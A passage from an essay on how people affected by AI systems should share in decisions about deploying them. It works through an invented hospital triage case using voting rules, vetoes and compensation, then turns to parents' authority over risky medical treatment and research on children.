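where *p* is the change in probability, *s* is the size of the loss that would remain after any correction, and *c* is what it would cost the person to avoid the system. An unconscious patient in an ambulance can't avoid it at any cost, so her stake is the full *p × s*. The formula also works for gains, with *s* as the size of the gain and *c* as the cost of getting the same benefit elsewhere. Someone who could easily use another hospital with the same software would lose little if hers refused it.

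Multiplying probability by severity is a simplification. By that formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000 equals a certain loss of $100, but many people would give the larger loss extra weight. The formula also leaves out the imbalance of power that the AI Act mentions. Powerlessness may strengthen a person's claim to a say, according to the argument from domination, but it doesn't by itself change how much she stands to lose.

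Other methods of identifying stakeholders mix what people have at stake with how much influence they have. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) recommends power, legitimacy, urgency and harm as criteria. For software that predicts whether prisoners awaiting trial will reoffend, this method picks out groups that represent the prisoners, but also judges, experts in algorithms, and politicians. For a tool that helps diagnose cancer, it picks out doctors and data scientists as well as patients. Such a list would be useful to someone who wants a project to succeed, since doctors who dislike a tool may not use it. But only harm and, to some extent, urgency measure what a person has at stake, so the method could rank a powerless patient below an official who risks nothing.

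### A hospital with 2,000 patients

In an invented case, a hospital is considering an AI system to rank 2,000 patients for treatment. Compared with the present routine, the system would prevent 12 deaths among 1,800 of the patients and cause 4 among the other 200, perhaps because it underrates their unusual symptoms. Nobody can avoid the system, and the figures are known in advance.

| | The 200 | The 1,800 | All 2,000 |
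|---|---|---|---|
| Change in deaths | 4 more | 12 fewer | 8 fewer |
| Change in each patient's chance of dying | up 2% | down about 0.67% | down 0.4% on average |

The change in risk is 2 percentage points for the 200 people (4 divided by 200) and about 0.67 for the 1,800 (12 divided by 1,800). The 200 are the most affected per person, with three times as much at stake as each of the others, but the 1,800 are the most affected as a group, because three times as many lives are at stake among them. Someone therefore has to choose a measure before the principle that "the most affected should decide" can be applied, and voting rules differ in which group they favour.

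Refusing the system would also harm people. If the hospital keeps its present routine, 12 of the 1,800 will die whom the system would have saved. Even if using the system counts as killing four people and refusing it only as letting twelve die, that difference doesn't affect how much each group has to lose, though it may affect how strongly they can complain. The twelve are easy to overlook because nobody will know who they were, whereas the four might leave a record of a wrong ranking and relatives who can point to it.

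The number of deaths may not be the best measure of severity. Suppose the twelve would each gain 5 years of life and the four would each lose 40. The 1,800 would then gain 60 years in total and the 200 would lose 160, so the 200 would be the most affected as a group as well as per person. Some people would object to counting a young person's death as a greater loss than an old person's, and the method for measuring stakes can't settle that dispute.

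The result also depends on how finely one divides the patients. If all four deaths occurred among 20 patients with one rare condition, each of those 20 would face an extra 20% risk of dying, and the other 180 would face no extra risk. If no patient could tell which group she was in, each one's chance of dying would fall by 0.4%, and all 2,000 would have reason to want the system. A hospital that reported only this average would hide the conflict between the patients the system helps and those it harms.

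How much each group has at stake also depends on the options being compared. Suppose nurses could recheck the ranking of each of the 200, which would reduce the deaths among them from four to one but slow the queue enough to lose two of the twelve lives saved among the 1,800. The system would then save nine lives on balance instead of eight. Choosing whether to add the recheck would change the risk of death by 1.5 percentage points for each of the 200, but by only about 0.11 points for each of the 1,800. A patient who would resist giving the 200 a veto over the whole system might willingly let them insist on the recheck.

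### People who are easy to miss

Deployers often ask users about a system, but the people with the most at stake may not be its users. For example, a patient may never know that the nurses use KATE. *Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025) traces part of the problem to participatory design, which began in the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s as a way to give workers more power. It has since become more of a way to improve products for their users, with little opportunity to question whether a product should exist.

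*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) is about people who influence AI systems and are influenced by them but have no direct relationship with them. Examples include Hollywood writers, who went on strike partly over the threat of AI to their jobs, and Reddit's volunteer moderators, who closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI developers. Such people are easy to leave out because they haven't signed a contract and aren't on any customer list. But the category also includes people who are not among the most affected. The paper's 12 interviewees included AI researchers and developers, some of whom may have considerable influence and little to lose. A writer whose income depends on the outcome has a much stronger claim to a say than someone whose old forum posts are among billions in a training set.

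Most electorates are defined by territory, so they leave out people abroad. Goodin, who wants political authority to follow people's dealings across borders, asks in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) how often, how widely, how deeply and how certainly people's lives affect one another. Those four questions are useful for AI. A local hospital's triage tool hardly affects anyone abroad, but a company that changes a hiring model used in fifty countries may affect foreign applicants more deeply than it affects most of its neighbours. Each decision about a system also needs to be considered separately. If a hospital in another country buys the same triage tool, its patients have a stake in that hospital's decision to deploy the tool and in the developer's decision to sell it, but little stake in UMass Memorial's decision to deploy it. Only a few proposed systems, such as superintelligence, might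 put everyone's life at stake in a single decision.

Many of the people a triage tool will affect in the future are already alive but don't yet know they will be patients. Current patients could probably represent them fairly well. People not yet born are harder to include, because they can't take part or choose a representative. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats them as a separate boundary problem and mentions proxies as a possible solution. Lagerspetz allows that a proxy might make decisions morally better, but he doesn't count this as participation, since the people represented never authorised the proxy.

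According to a well-known argument, today's decisions can't make people several generations ahead better or worse off, which would weaken the case for including them. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so in the long run different people will exist under each policy. Nobody born under one policy would have been better off under the other, because they wouldn't have been born. Even if this is right, it doesn't justify ignoring a child who would be born either way and who will be in the emergency department in five years.

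### Dilution

Adding people to the list can reduce the influence of those with the most at stake. Young worries that panels chosen to represent the general public dilute the concerns of the people a system affects most. Her example is the Community Forums that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where thousands of people from around the world considered questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. She admires the forums' scale but thinks such projects often produce rather abstract opinions.

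The hospital case shows how severe dilution can be. A random panel of 100 from the 2,000 patients would include about ten of the 200. If the hospital instead drew the panel from a city of 200,000 people, the chance of including any of the 200 would be less than one in ten.

Goodin has argued that adding unaffected people to a vote does no harm, because people with no interests at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz discusses this claim using an example in which a decision affects 1,000 people and a million unaffected people also vote. He objects that real voters follow prejudices and opinions about how others should live, so they won't split evenly.

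Even random votes wouldn't cancel exactly. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides would typically be around 1,000 votes, as large as the whole affected group. The affected people would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way, and more often if they disagreed.

Young recommends starting with the people most likely to be harmed, and expects the resulting changes to protect everyone else too. That is often plausible, since a tool that works for patients who speak little English may well have clearer instructions for everybody. But if the 200 persuaded the hospital to reject the ranking system, they would protect themselves, while the 1,800 would lose twelve lives. The hospital could make sure it heard from both groups by choosing panel members from each separately. It would then have to decide how many seats each group should get. If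 the groups had equal seats, each of the 200 would have nine times the representation of each of the 1,800. If seats were proportional to group size, the 200 would have one seat in ten.

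## Choosing between consultation, a weighted vote and a veto

The number of seats the 200 get on a patients' panel matters little if the hospital can ignore the panel. But if the panel's decision is final, half the seats would let the 200 block a system that would save twelve of the other 1,800 patients.

### From being heard to being in charge

The best-known scale of public power is Sherry Arnstein's eight-rung ladder (1969). Arnstein thought officials running American anti-poverty programmes could claim to have considered everyone while changing nothing. She didn't count the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, and thought citizens had real power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

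Coventry City Council's *Arnstein ladder of participation* describes what people can do on the higher rungs. Under consultation, they answer surveys and go to meetings. Under placation, the authorities put a few hand-picked people on a committee but can reject their advice. Under partnership, citizens and the authorities share decisions, perhaps through a joint committee. Under delegated power, citizens hold a clear majority on a committee that can make decisions, and under citizen control they run the whole programme. If UMass Memorial had surveyed its patients about the triage tool KATE, that would have been consultation. If it had put two patients on a committee that only advised the managers, that would have been placation.

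The Democracy Levels, a scale that Ovadya and colleagues designed for AI, measure how much of a decision an organisation hands over to a democratic process, such as a panel chosen by lot.

| Level | What the process can do | How it might work in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone | Managers choose the triage tool |
| 1 | Inform a decision, when the organisation wants it to | Managers ask a patients' panel for its views and interpret them |
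| 2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The panel writes the conditions of use, and the board can strike one out for a listed reason |
| 3 | Make a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the remit | The panel says yes or no, and the managers comply |
| 4 | Make binding decisions whenever a set event occurs | Every proposal to buy triage software goes to the panel |
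| 5 | Decide when and how such processes take place, under checks and balances | Patients help decide which purchases go to the panel |

At level 2 the organisation holds the veto, the reverse of a patients' veto. The step from level 3 to level 4 also matters because a power to refuse has little effect if managers choose when to ask. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, say that AI companies often consult the public only about parts of a system, such as its user interface, and can keep contentious matters off the agenda. One organisation can also be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a company that puts the release of a new model at level 2 and the rules for the model's behaviour at level 4. The public would then have more power over how the model behaves than over whether the company releases it.

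Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level for every decision. If the participants are badly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate, a binding process commits the organisation to a bad decision. They also ask whether the organisation can bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it.

Neither scale measures how power is divided among the people who receive it. A panel elected by all 2,000 patients could reach level 5, and the 1,800 could still outvote the 200 on every question.

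### An experiment with snacks

In the experiment that Wielinga and Buijsman cite, most groups left an algorithm's division of goods unchanged but thought it fairer once they could change it. Lee, Jain and colleagues describe the experiment in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). It involved 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven, and the goods were snacks and drinks that participants kept. Participants rated the division's fairness three times: when they first saw it, after an explanation of the rules and everyone's preferences, and after trying out other divisions and discussing them as a group.

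Seeing everyone's preferences made some participants think the division fairer and others less fair, while control had a more consistent effect. But all the groups went through the stages in the same order, and participants were given control and a conversation at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Many participants said it helped to hear why somebody else wanted an item. The most anyone could lose was also something like a bar of chocolate, and a person who felt lucky could give one away, whereas patients can't give away part of their chance of surviving. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that people value a power they seldom use, but it is little help in deciding how a group should settle a conflict over who bears a risk of death.

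### Votes in proportion to stakes

One way to protect people who have a lot to lose is to give them more votes. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They think we already follow this rule in many cases. Towns decide local matters, shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and individuals decide what to believe or where to live. Equal votes suit a general election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it.

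Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake as an effect on how well someone's life goes, so feeling strongly about a question doesn't earn a person extra votes. Quadratic voting, by contrast, gives each voter a budget of credits. Casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits, and people can put more credits toward the questions they care about most. Cohen and Suzor object that quadratic voting does nothing to restrain a majority that is strongly opposed to equality. Expertise doesn't earn extra votes under the proportional rule either. A doctor can still influence the decision by persuading patients, whose votes then reflect her view.

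Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about weighted votes. In a choice between options *x* and *y*, give each person *i* a vote with the weight

*weight = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|*

where *Iᵢ* is how well off that person would be under an option, and *f* is a function that can make a gain count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If all the voters choose the option that is better for them, the winner will always be the option with the larger total of *f(I)* across everyone. The proof is short. The total weight on each side is what its members would gain from winning, measured by *f*, so the side that wins is the side with more to gain.

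In the hospital case, suppose that each percentage point of risk counts equally for everyone. The 1,800 patients then have a total weight of 12, because the system would prevent twelve deaths among them, and the 200 have a total weight of 4. The table also shows what would happen if the system prevented only three deaths. It assumes that all the patients vote to lower their own risk.

| Rule | 12 deaths prevented, 4 caused | 3 deaths prevented, 4 caused |
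|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | Deploy, 1,800 to 200 | Deploy, 1,800 to 200 |
| Stake-weighted vote | Deploy, 12 to 4 | Refuse, 4 to 3 |
| Veto for the 200 | Refuse, or exempt the 200 | Refuse, or exempt the 200 |

An equal vote gives the same result in both cases, although in the second the system would kill more people than it saved. A weighted vote prevents that mistake, but it doesn't protect the 200 when many other people have smaller stakes that are still serious. In the first case, each of the 200 has three times the voting weight of any other patient, but there are nine times as many other patients. The 200 would win only if *f* more than tripled the weight of their losses, perhaps because they were already much sicker than everyone else. People would disagree about how much extra weight being sicker deserved.

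The weighted vote does better at setting the terms of deployment. Having nurses recheck the ranking of each of the 200 would save three of them but lead to two more deaths among the 1,800. In an equal vote, the 1,800 would reject the recheck, even though it saves one life on balance. In a weighted vote, it would pass by 3 to 2. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure stakes separately for each pair of options because a person's stakes can differ from one choice to another. Here, each of the 1,800 has six times as much at stake in whether to have the system at all as in whether to add the recheck.

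An obvious objection is that if someone can measure the stakes this precisely, a vote is unnecessary. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This is a good answer for questions such as whether triage software should read psychiatric histories, but a weaker one for the hospital case, where we already know from the figures who gains and who loses, so the vote only repeats the calculation.

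Whoever estimates the stakes also controls how much each person's vote counts. If the hospital put the added risk to the 200 at 0.5 percentage points instead of 2, it would cut their voting weight by three-quarters. Angell and Huseby also want votes to reflect stakes, but they think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting the weights is open to serious objections. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their rule as a guideline and don't insist on exact proportions.

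### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

If no patient knew which group she was in, all 2,000 would have reason to agree to the system, because it lowers the average risk of dying by 0.4 percentage points. Some people would conclude that the 200 have no right to complain later.

That would be a strong argument if the patients had agreed beforehand, as people do when they buy insurance. But in the hospital case nobody asked them, and the hospital now knows who the 200 are. It can only say that they would have agreed. Someone who would have taken a bet on a horse at good odds, if anyone had offered it, doesn't owe the money when the horse loses. Similarly, the gain of 0.4 points is a reason to deploy the system and suggests that the hospital wasn't simply favouring one group, but it doesn't mean that the 200 consented.

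It is also unclear what people would agree to. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that people who didn't know their own position wouldn't all follow the same rule for dealing with risk. One patient might accept the system based on the average risk. A more cautious patient might refuse because risk rises by two points in the worst group she could land in. A philosopher could stipulate that everyone goes by the average, but then the result would come from the stipulation and not from anyone's agreement.

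The argument from advance agreement is stronger when a hospital makes many such decisions and different patients lose each time, because each patient could expect to benefit overall. If patients with unusual symptoms lose every time, the average for all patients is a poor guide to their own prospects.

### A veto for each person

Medicine gives each patient a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that one patient with no expertise can refuse a treatment that many expert doctors recommend. This works because one patient's refusal doesn't stop a surgeon from operating on others.

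Hansson imagines a society in which nobody may expose anyone else to a risk without that person's actual consent. You could forbid everyone else to drive in your town, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a factory that everyone needs but a few neighbours could stop. In *Power Inversion Democracy*, Guerrero argues more generally that groups that need everyone's agreement before they do anything may be unable to act at all.

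*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) applies a dilemma raised by Hansson's argument to the release of AI models. Giving each person a veto amounts to banning projects that affect many people. Hansson thinks any weaker arrangement should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that AI companies should at least have democratically legitimate collective consent for their most ambitious plans. By the definitions used here, that would be permission, since the people who lost the vote would not have consented.

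Unanimity quickly becomes unlikely as a group grows. If each of *n* people independently agrees with probability *p*, the chance that they all agree is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.999, that chance is about 0.37 for 1,000 people and about 0.00005 for 10,000. To have a 90% chance of unanimous agreement among 10,000 people, a deployer would need a proposal that each person had less than about a one-in-95,000 chance of refusing.

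Assuming that people decide independently makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because people who talk to one another and trust the same sources tend to agree or refuse together. But in a large enough crowd someone will probably refuse out of distrust, principle or misunderstanding, and in the hospital case 200 people have a strong reason to refuse. Giving vetoes to groups instead of individuals is far less likely to block deployment. If ten groups each had a veto and each independently agreed with probability 0.95, all ten would agree about 60% of the time.

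The dilemma also doesn't arise when a deployer can exempt people who refuse. An employer could offer job applicants a human interviewer instead of screening software, and a clinic could let patients decline an AI diagnosis. As long as refusing didn't disadvantage them, each person could have a real veto over her own case without blocking the system for everyone else. Individual consent is impractical mainly for systems that act on a shared resource, such as a hospital queue.

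### Hold-outs and compensation

Some people refuse because they want to be paid. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, 1972) gives an example. A thousand people each own a parcel of land worth $8,000 to them, or $8 million in total. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each, or $10 million in total, to turn the land into a park, so a sale could make everyone better off. But each owner can hold out for some or all of the $2 million difference, and if enough owners do, the town gives up.

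Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways for the law to protect something that belongs to a person. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage it without permission, but must pay an amount that a court or official sets. The law can also make something inalienable, which means the owner may not sell it at all. A veto over AI deployment works like a property rule. A right only to compensation works like a liability rule, and would let a hospital deploy its system over the objections of the 200 as long as it paid them.

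This gets rid of hold-outs, but it requires someone to put a price on the risk. At the earlier illustrative figure of $10 million per death, an added 2% risk of dying would be worth $200,000, and the hospital would owe the 200 $40 million in total. Few hospitals would pay that, although being asked to might persuade one to look for a safer design. Some patients would refuse the risk at any price, but under a liability rule the hospital could go ahead anyway. A rich enough deployer could therefore ignore any objection.

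Paying only the victims would be cheaper, but it is often impossible to tell who they are. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About fifteen of them become ill, five because of the chemical, but nobody can tell which five. The same would be true of the 200 patients if some of them were going to die anyway. The hospital might know that its system had caused about four deaths, but no family could prove that their relative's death was one of them. If the hospital compensated only proven victims, it would then pay nobody. It is safer to pay everyone exposed to the risk, and to pay them beforehand, since the people who die can't collect.

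If a group holds the veto, the hospital still has to bargain, but it has to strike only one deal. Bargaining can also be useful, because the 200 might ask for something that protects them, such as more nurses to recheck their rankings, which would be better than either a flat refusal or a cheque. It isn't always possible to tell a frightened patient from one holding out for a better offer, so a sensible rule would probably limit a group's demands to measures that reduce the danger or make up for it.

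### A veto for a group

The best option in the hospital case may be one that nobody has proposed. If nurses could go on ranking the 200 in the old way without delaying anyone else, the system would save twelve lives without causing any deaths. Any voting rule would favour this exemption over deploying the system for everyone, since it helps the 200 and leaves the 1,800 no worse off. But someone has to put it on the ballot, and managers who expect to win by 1,800 to 200 have little reason to look for it. If the 200 have a veto, the managers have to find an option that the 200 will accept.

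Sometimes there is no such option, for example because the two groups share a queue that can't work under two systems at once. A veto for the 200 would then save four of them but lead to twelve more deaths among other people. Even with the recheck, one more of the 200 would die than under the present routine, so they will still refuse if they vote purely out of self-interest.

A veto also favours the existing arrangement. Suppose the hospital has used the system for years and now proposes to drop it. The 1,800 would lose twelve lives, so if the group facing the largest total loss had a veto, it would keep the system. The patients and figures are the same as before, but the result is the opposite because the system is already in use. Giving both groups a veto would only make any change harder. Letting refusals expire after a year or two, or when new evidence appears, would help more because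 the hospital could ask again.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes over the military use of AI. The vetoes would apply to transferring or deploying the results of research, but not to doing or publishing it. A veto would require a listed trigger, such as credible signs of military use, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, or a violation of international law. Decisions would be collective and open to appeal. Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most exposed to these uses to have this power, including people in regions where armed forces would use autonomous weapons.

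The people a weapon may kill and the people it may protect both have very large stakes. If only one side in a war held the veto, it would presumably block every weapon aimed at it. Restricting the veto to listed grounds is a sensible way to limit this problem, but the ground "credible military integration" is so broad that it would cover nearly any military project, including a purely defensive one.

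The proposal is also unclear about how much power the affected communities would have. Sahoo and colleagues say that these communities should hold the veto directly, but also that their representatives should have as much power as technical experts and ethicists on the bodies that oversee surveillance. If those bodies decide by majority vote, the experts and ethicists could outvote the communities' representatives.

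Sahoo and colleagues argue that vetoes have already worked in other dangerous fields, citing nuclear inspections, the boards that review medical research, and export controls. The power in those cases belongs mainly to official or professional bodies, so they are weaker evidence for vetoes held by affected communities. An appendix gives a toy mathematical model of a chain of six organisations, in which the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce without a veto is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. Sahoo and colleagues set the share with a veto at 100%, so the model assumes that a veto works, which is the claim that most needs evidence. They acknowledge that hostile actors could capture the bodies that hold vetoes, and they call for studies of real veto decisions.

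### When a group's answer isn't final

If a refusal can save four lives but lead to twelve deaths, there should be some way to override it. It is hard to write an exception that a deployer can't use whenever it likes. Hansson's condition for imposing a risk without consent is a useful starting point. He rejects weaker rules and concludes that the risk must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

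One rule for imposing risks would allow any risk that brings a greater benefit to anyone, which would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. A second rule would allow any system of risks that leaves each person better off. People could then exchange risks. For example, you might live near a factory whose products I use, while I live near one whose products you use. But this rule would also let a society give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires the system to be equitable.

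Even a fair system may put too much danger on one person. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory and only one repairman can stop it. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, so about ten deaths are likely. Sending in the repairman minimises expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could still decline, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

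These arguments suggest that someone may override a group's refusal only under four conditions:

1. Refusing would seriously harm other people, and would clearly do more harm than deploying the system would do to the group. Saving money isn't enough.
2. The deployer has looked for exemptions and other safeguards, and none would solve the problem.
3. No member of the group would face an extreme risk.
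4. The group gets a fair share of the benefits from the wider system of risks, or something else that makes up for the danger.

These conditions give the group precedence but not an absolute veto. In the hospital case, if no exemption is possible, preventing twelve deaths while causing four would probably meet the first condition. An added risk of 2% is serious but far below the repairman's 90%, so an override might be justified if the 200 got priority for extra care. If the system prevented only three deaths, their refusal should stand. It should probably also stand if all four deaths fell on 20 patients with one rare condition, because each would face an added risk of 20%. People can reasonably disagree about where a risk becomes extreme.

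Neither the hospital, which wants to deploy the system, nor the group should decide whether the conditions are met. A court could decide, since courts play a similar role when they overrule guardians, or a panel of ordinary citizens could. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, favours democratic control of AI through the state and citizens' assemblies. He accepts in general that people affected by an activity should control it, but he thinks it is hard to identify them exactly and that states are the main means of enforcing laws. A citizens' assembly would include few of the 200, which would be a serious defect if it were meant to express their interests, but matters less if it only has to judge whether the hospital has met a stated test. For asylum seekers a court may be safer, because citizens on a panel could share the government's hostility to them.

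Even a group's agreement may not be enough. The 1,800 can't waive the rights of the 200, and no group can permit serious harm to outsiders. A majority within a group can also disregard a minority within it. If only 20 of the 200 were in danger, the other 180 could approve the system without risk to themselves, so their approval would be weak evidence that it was acceptable to the 20. The 20 should then be able to refuse separately, or at least have an independent body review the decision.

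The law also rightly forbids some things even when people agree to them. Under Calabresi and Melamed's third kind of protection, an employer couldn't buy applicants' permission to use software that discriminates unlawfully. A patients' council shouldn't be able to exempt a hospital from the safety rules for medical devices, because those rules also protect the patients who voted against the council.

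Agreement counts for less when people have no acceptable alternative. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that someone pushed into a bad job by poverty hasn't freely accepted how her employer exercises power over her. Similarly, nearly all welfare claimants would probably agree to let software monitor their bank accounts if refusing meant losing their payments. Before relying on that agreement, the welfare agency should have to show that claimants could have refused and still been paid.

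## How guardians' authority over risky interventions works

Unlike a welfare claimant, who can say whether she objects to software monitoring her bank account even if poverty leaves her little choice, a baby can't express a view about a risk. Medicine has therefore had to settle who may accept a risk on a child's behalf, and when somebody else may overrule that person.

### Why permission comes first

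In American law, a doctor who treats a competent patient without informed consent commits battery. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, the paediatrician and bioethicist Douglas Diekema (2004) explains that patients who can't decide for themselves still have the right to consent or refuse, but someone else has to exercise it for them. For a child, that is usually a parent.

English law has a similar starting point. The High Court's *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates & Ors* (2017) quotes an earlier ruling that the basic question is whether it is lawful to give a treatment, not whether it is lawful to withhold it. So a surgeon may not operate unless someone with authority agrees. Getting agreement first matters because parents who learned of an operation afterwards could complain or sue, but could no longer protect their child from it.

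Diekema gives four reasons for trusting parents with this power. Most parents care about their children and know them well, so they tend to choose well for them. Parents are also better placed than outsiders to weigh one family member's interests against another's. They should be free to raise children by their own values, and families need some freedom from intrusion to flourish.

Only the first of these reasons rests on the child's own interests, and it has limits. A mother may know how her son copes with pain, but she probably doesn't know what a new drug will do to his liver. Under the principles the English High Court applied in the Yates case, the views of parents who spend a lot of time with a sick child may have particular value because they know how the child reacts. The parents' own wishes are irrelevant, except where they show how valuable the relationship is to the child.

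### Research on children

American rules on research with children specify what a parent's permission can authorize. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued them in 1983, in *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research*, and they cover all research on children that the department conducts or supports. Before a study starts, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must place it in one of four categories. The rules define "minimal risk" as roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up.

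| Section of the rules | Risk to the child | Could the study benefit the child directly? | Whose permission | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | Minimal | It need not | One parent can be enough | None specific to this category |
| 46.405 | More than minimal | Yes | One parent can be enough | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as the alternatives offer |
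| 46.406 | Slightly more than minimal | No | Both parents | The study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition, through experiences much like those the child has or can expect |
| 46.407 | Outside the other categories | It need not | Both parents | The study addresses a serious problem for children, and the head of HHS approves it after consulting experts and the public |

Research on leukaemia could fall into any of the four categories. A questionnaire for young patients would probably carry minimal risk. A new drug, even a fairly dangerous one, could come under section 46.405 because it might put the child into remission. An extra spinal tap, done only to learn about the disease, might come under 46.406, since children with leukaemia have spinal taps anyway. The same procedure on healthy children would not qualify, because they don't have the disease, so researchers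 would have to persuade the head of HHS to allow it.

The rules require more agreement when the child has no prospect of benefiting personally. When both parents must agree, either can refuse on the child's behalf. However, one parent's permission is enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child.

Parents can keep their child out of a study that the IRB has approved, but they can't enrol her in one that it has rejected. Because the IRB judges the risk independently, the rules don't rely on parents to recognise an unacceptable study, and a parent who is desperate or badly informed can do only limited damage by saying yes.

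The child has a say too. HHS defines assent as a child's affirmative agreement to take part, so a child who just doesn't object has not assented. There is no fixed age for assent. The IRB decides whether children are able to give it based on their age, maturity and psychological state, and can decide for a whole group or for each child. It may let a study go ahead without assent if the children are too young to consult, or if the study offers an important benefit that they can't get elsewhere. A ten-year-old's refusal could therefore spare her the extra spinal tap, but wouldn't necessarily keep her off the new drug.

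Some children have no parent who can safely play this role, but the rules don't then leave the decision to the researchers. In a study of neglected or abused children, for example, the IRB may waive parental permission only if another suitable protection replaces it. If a child is a ward of the state, research in the two categories that need both parents' agreement also requires an advocate for the child. The advocate must have no connection with the study, the researchers or the organisation that acts as guardian.

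### Why refusing treatment is different

Under the research rules, researchers can't enrol a child whose parents have refused unless a waiver applies, and the parents don't have to give a good reason. In medical treatment, by contrast, a court can order a life-saving blood transfusion over the parents' objections, under an old doctrine that the state may act as a substitute parent for people who can't look after themselves.

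The difference makes sense if the guardian's power exists mainly for the child's sake. A child may die without a transfusion, but she loses nothing by being kept out of a study that has no prospect of benefiting her. Other patients may lose some useful knowledge if she doesn't take part, but she has no duty to let her body be used to provide it.

Many cases fall between these two, and there the weight of a refusal seems to depend on how well the treatment works. Diekema discusses Colin Newmark, a boy with an aggressive lymphoma whose parents were Christian Scientists and refused chemotherapy. He would die without it, and it gave him a less than 40% chance of surviving. Delaware wanted to treat him anyway, but its Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the treatment was unlikely to work and was itself toxic and dangerous. A fair objection to the ruling is that even this chance is worth a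 great deal to a child who would otherwise die. If parents may still refuse a treatment that offers that much, they can presumably refuse one whose benefits nobody has demonstrated.

### Standards for judging a guardian

Courts and ethicists have used several tests to decide whether a guardian has chosen acceptably.

Under substituted judgement, the guardian tries to decide as the dependant would have done. This works best for adults who once had views about their treatment. If a woman refused blood transfusions throughout her adult life and is now unconscious, her guardian has good evidence of what she would want. A baby has never had views about treatment, so there is no fact about what the baby would have decided.

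Under the best-interests test, a guardian must choose whatever is best for the dependant overall. Diekema thinks this standard is too demanding for parents. They may send a child to an ordinary school when a better one exists, or put a sibling's interests first. He admits to putting his own children in the car, at some measurable risk, to get a coffee. If the state could intervene whenever parents chose something less than the best, it could intervene in every family.

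He proposes a harm threshold instead, under which the state may force treatment on a child only if eight conditions hold:

1. The parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent.
3. The treatment is necessary to prevent it.
4. The treatment is of proven efficacy.
5. The treatment doesn't itself carry a significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits and burdens is much better than that of the parents' choice.
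6. No other option would prevent the harm while being more acceptable to the parents.
7. The state would intervene in all similar cases.
8. Most parents would agree that intervening was reasonable.

These conditions leave parents a lot of discretion. Diekema thinks they would rarely justify vaccinating a child by force for her own sake, because a child in a well-vaccinated town is unlikely to catch measles. If she had a deep, dirty wound, the state might insist on a tetanus injection, but it couldn't add a chickenpox vaccine at the same time. Protecting other people from infection is a separate reason for intervening and isn't part of a guardian's duty to the child.

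### A refused transfusion

Suppose a child will die without a blood transfusion, and her parents refuse it because they are Jehovah's Witnesses. Nearly everyone thinks a court should order the transfusion, but the reason differs from test to test.

The best-interests test supports the transfusion only if the court sets aside the parents' beliefs. They may sincerely think that the transfusion would deprive their daughter of salvation, which would matter far more than her life on earth. A court that calls the transfusion best for her is choosing between values, although the test makes this look like a finding about the child.

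Under the harm threshold, the parents' reasons don't matter. A court would order the transfusion because death is a serious harm and transfusions are safe and effective, and it would do so just as readily if the parents had refused for fear of contaminated blood. If there is time, the doctors should first look for a bloodless treatment the parents would accept. The threshold still involves a value judgment, since a judge has to count death as worse than damnation, but it limits the court to harms that people of almost any outlook would recognise.

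### Charlie Gard

Charlie Gard's parents wanted an intervention that his doctors opposed. Charlie was born in August 2016 with a rare genetic disease. By the following spring he could breathe only with a ventilator, and his doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London thought his brain damage was severe and irreversible. His parents agreed that his life as it stood wasn't worth sustaining, but they wanted to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment called nucleoside therapy. The hospital had considered trying the therapy before he got worse, but now it asked the High Court to rule that it could withdraw the ventilator and that the therapy was not in his interests.

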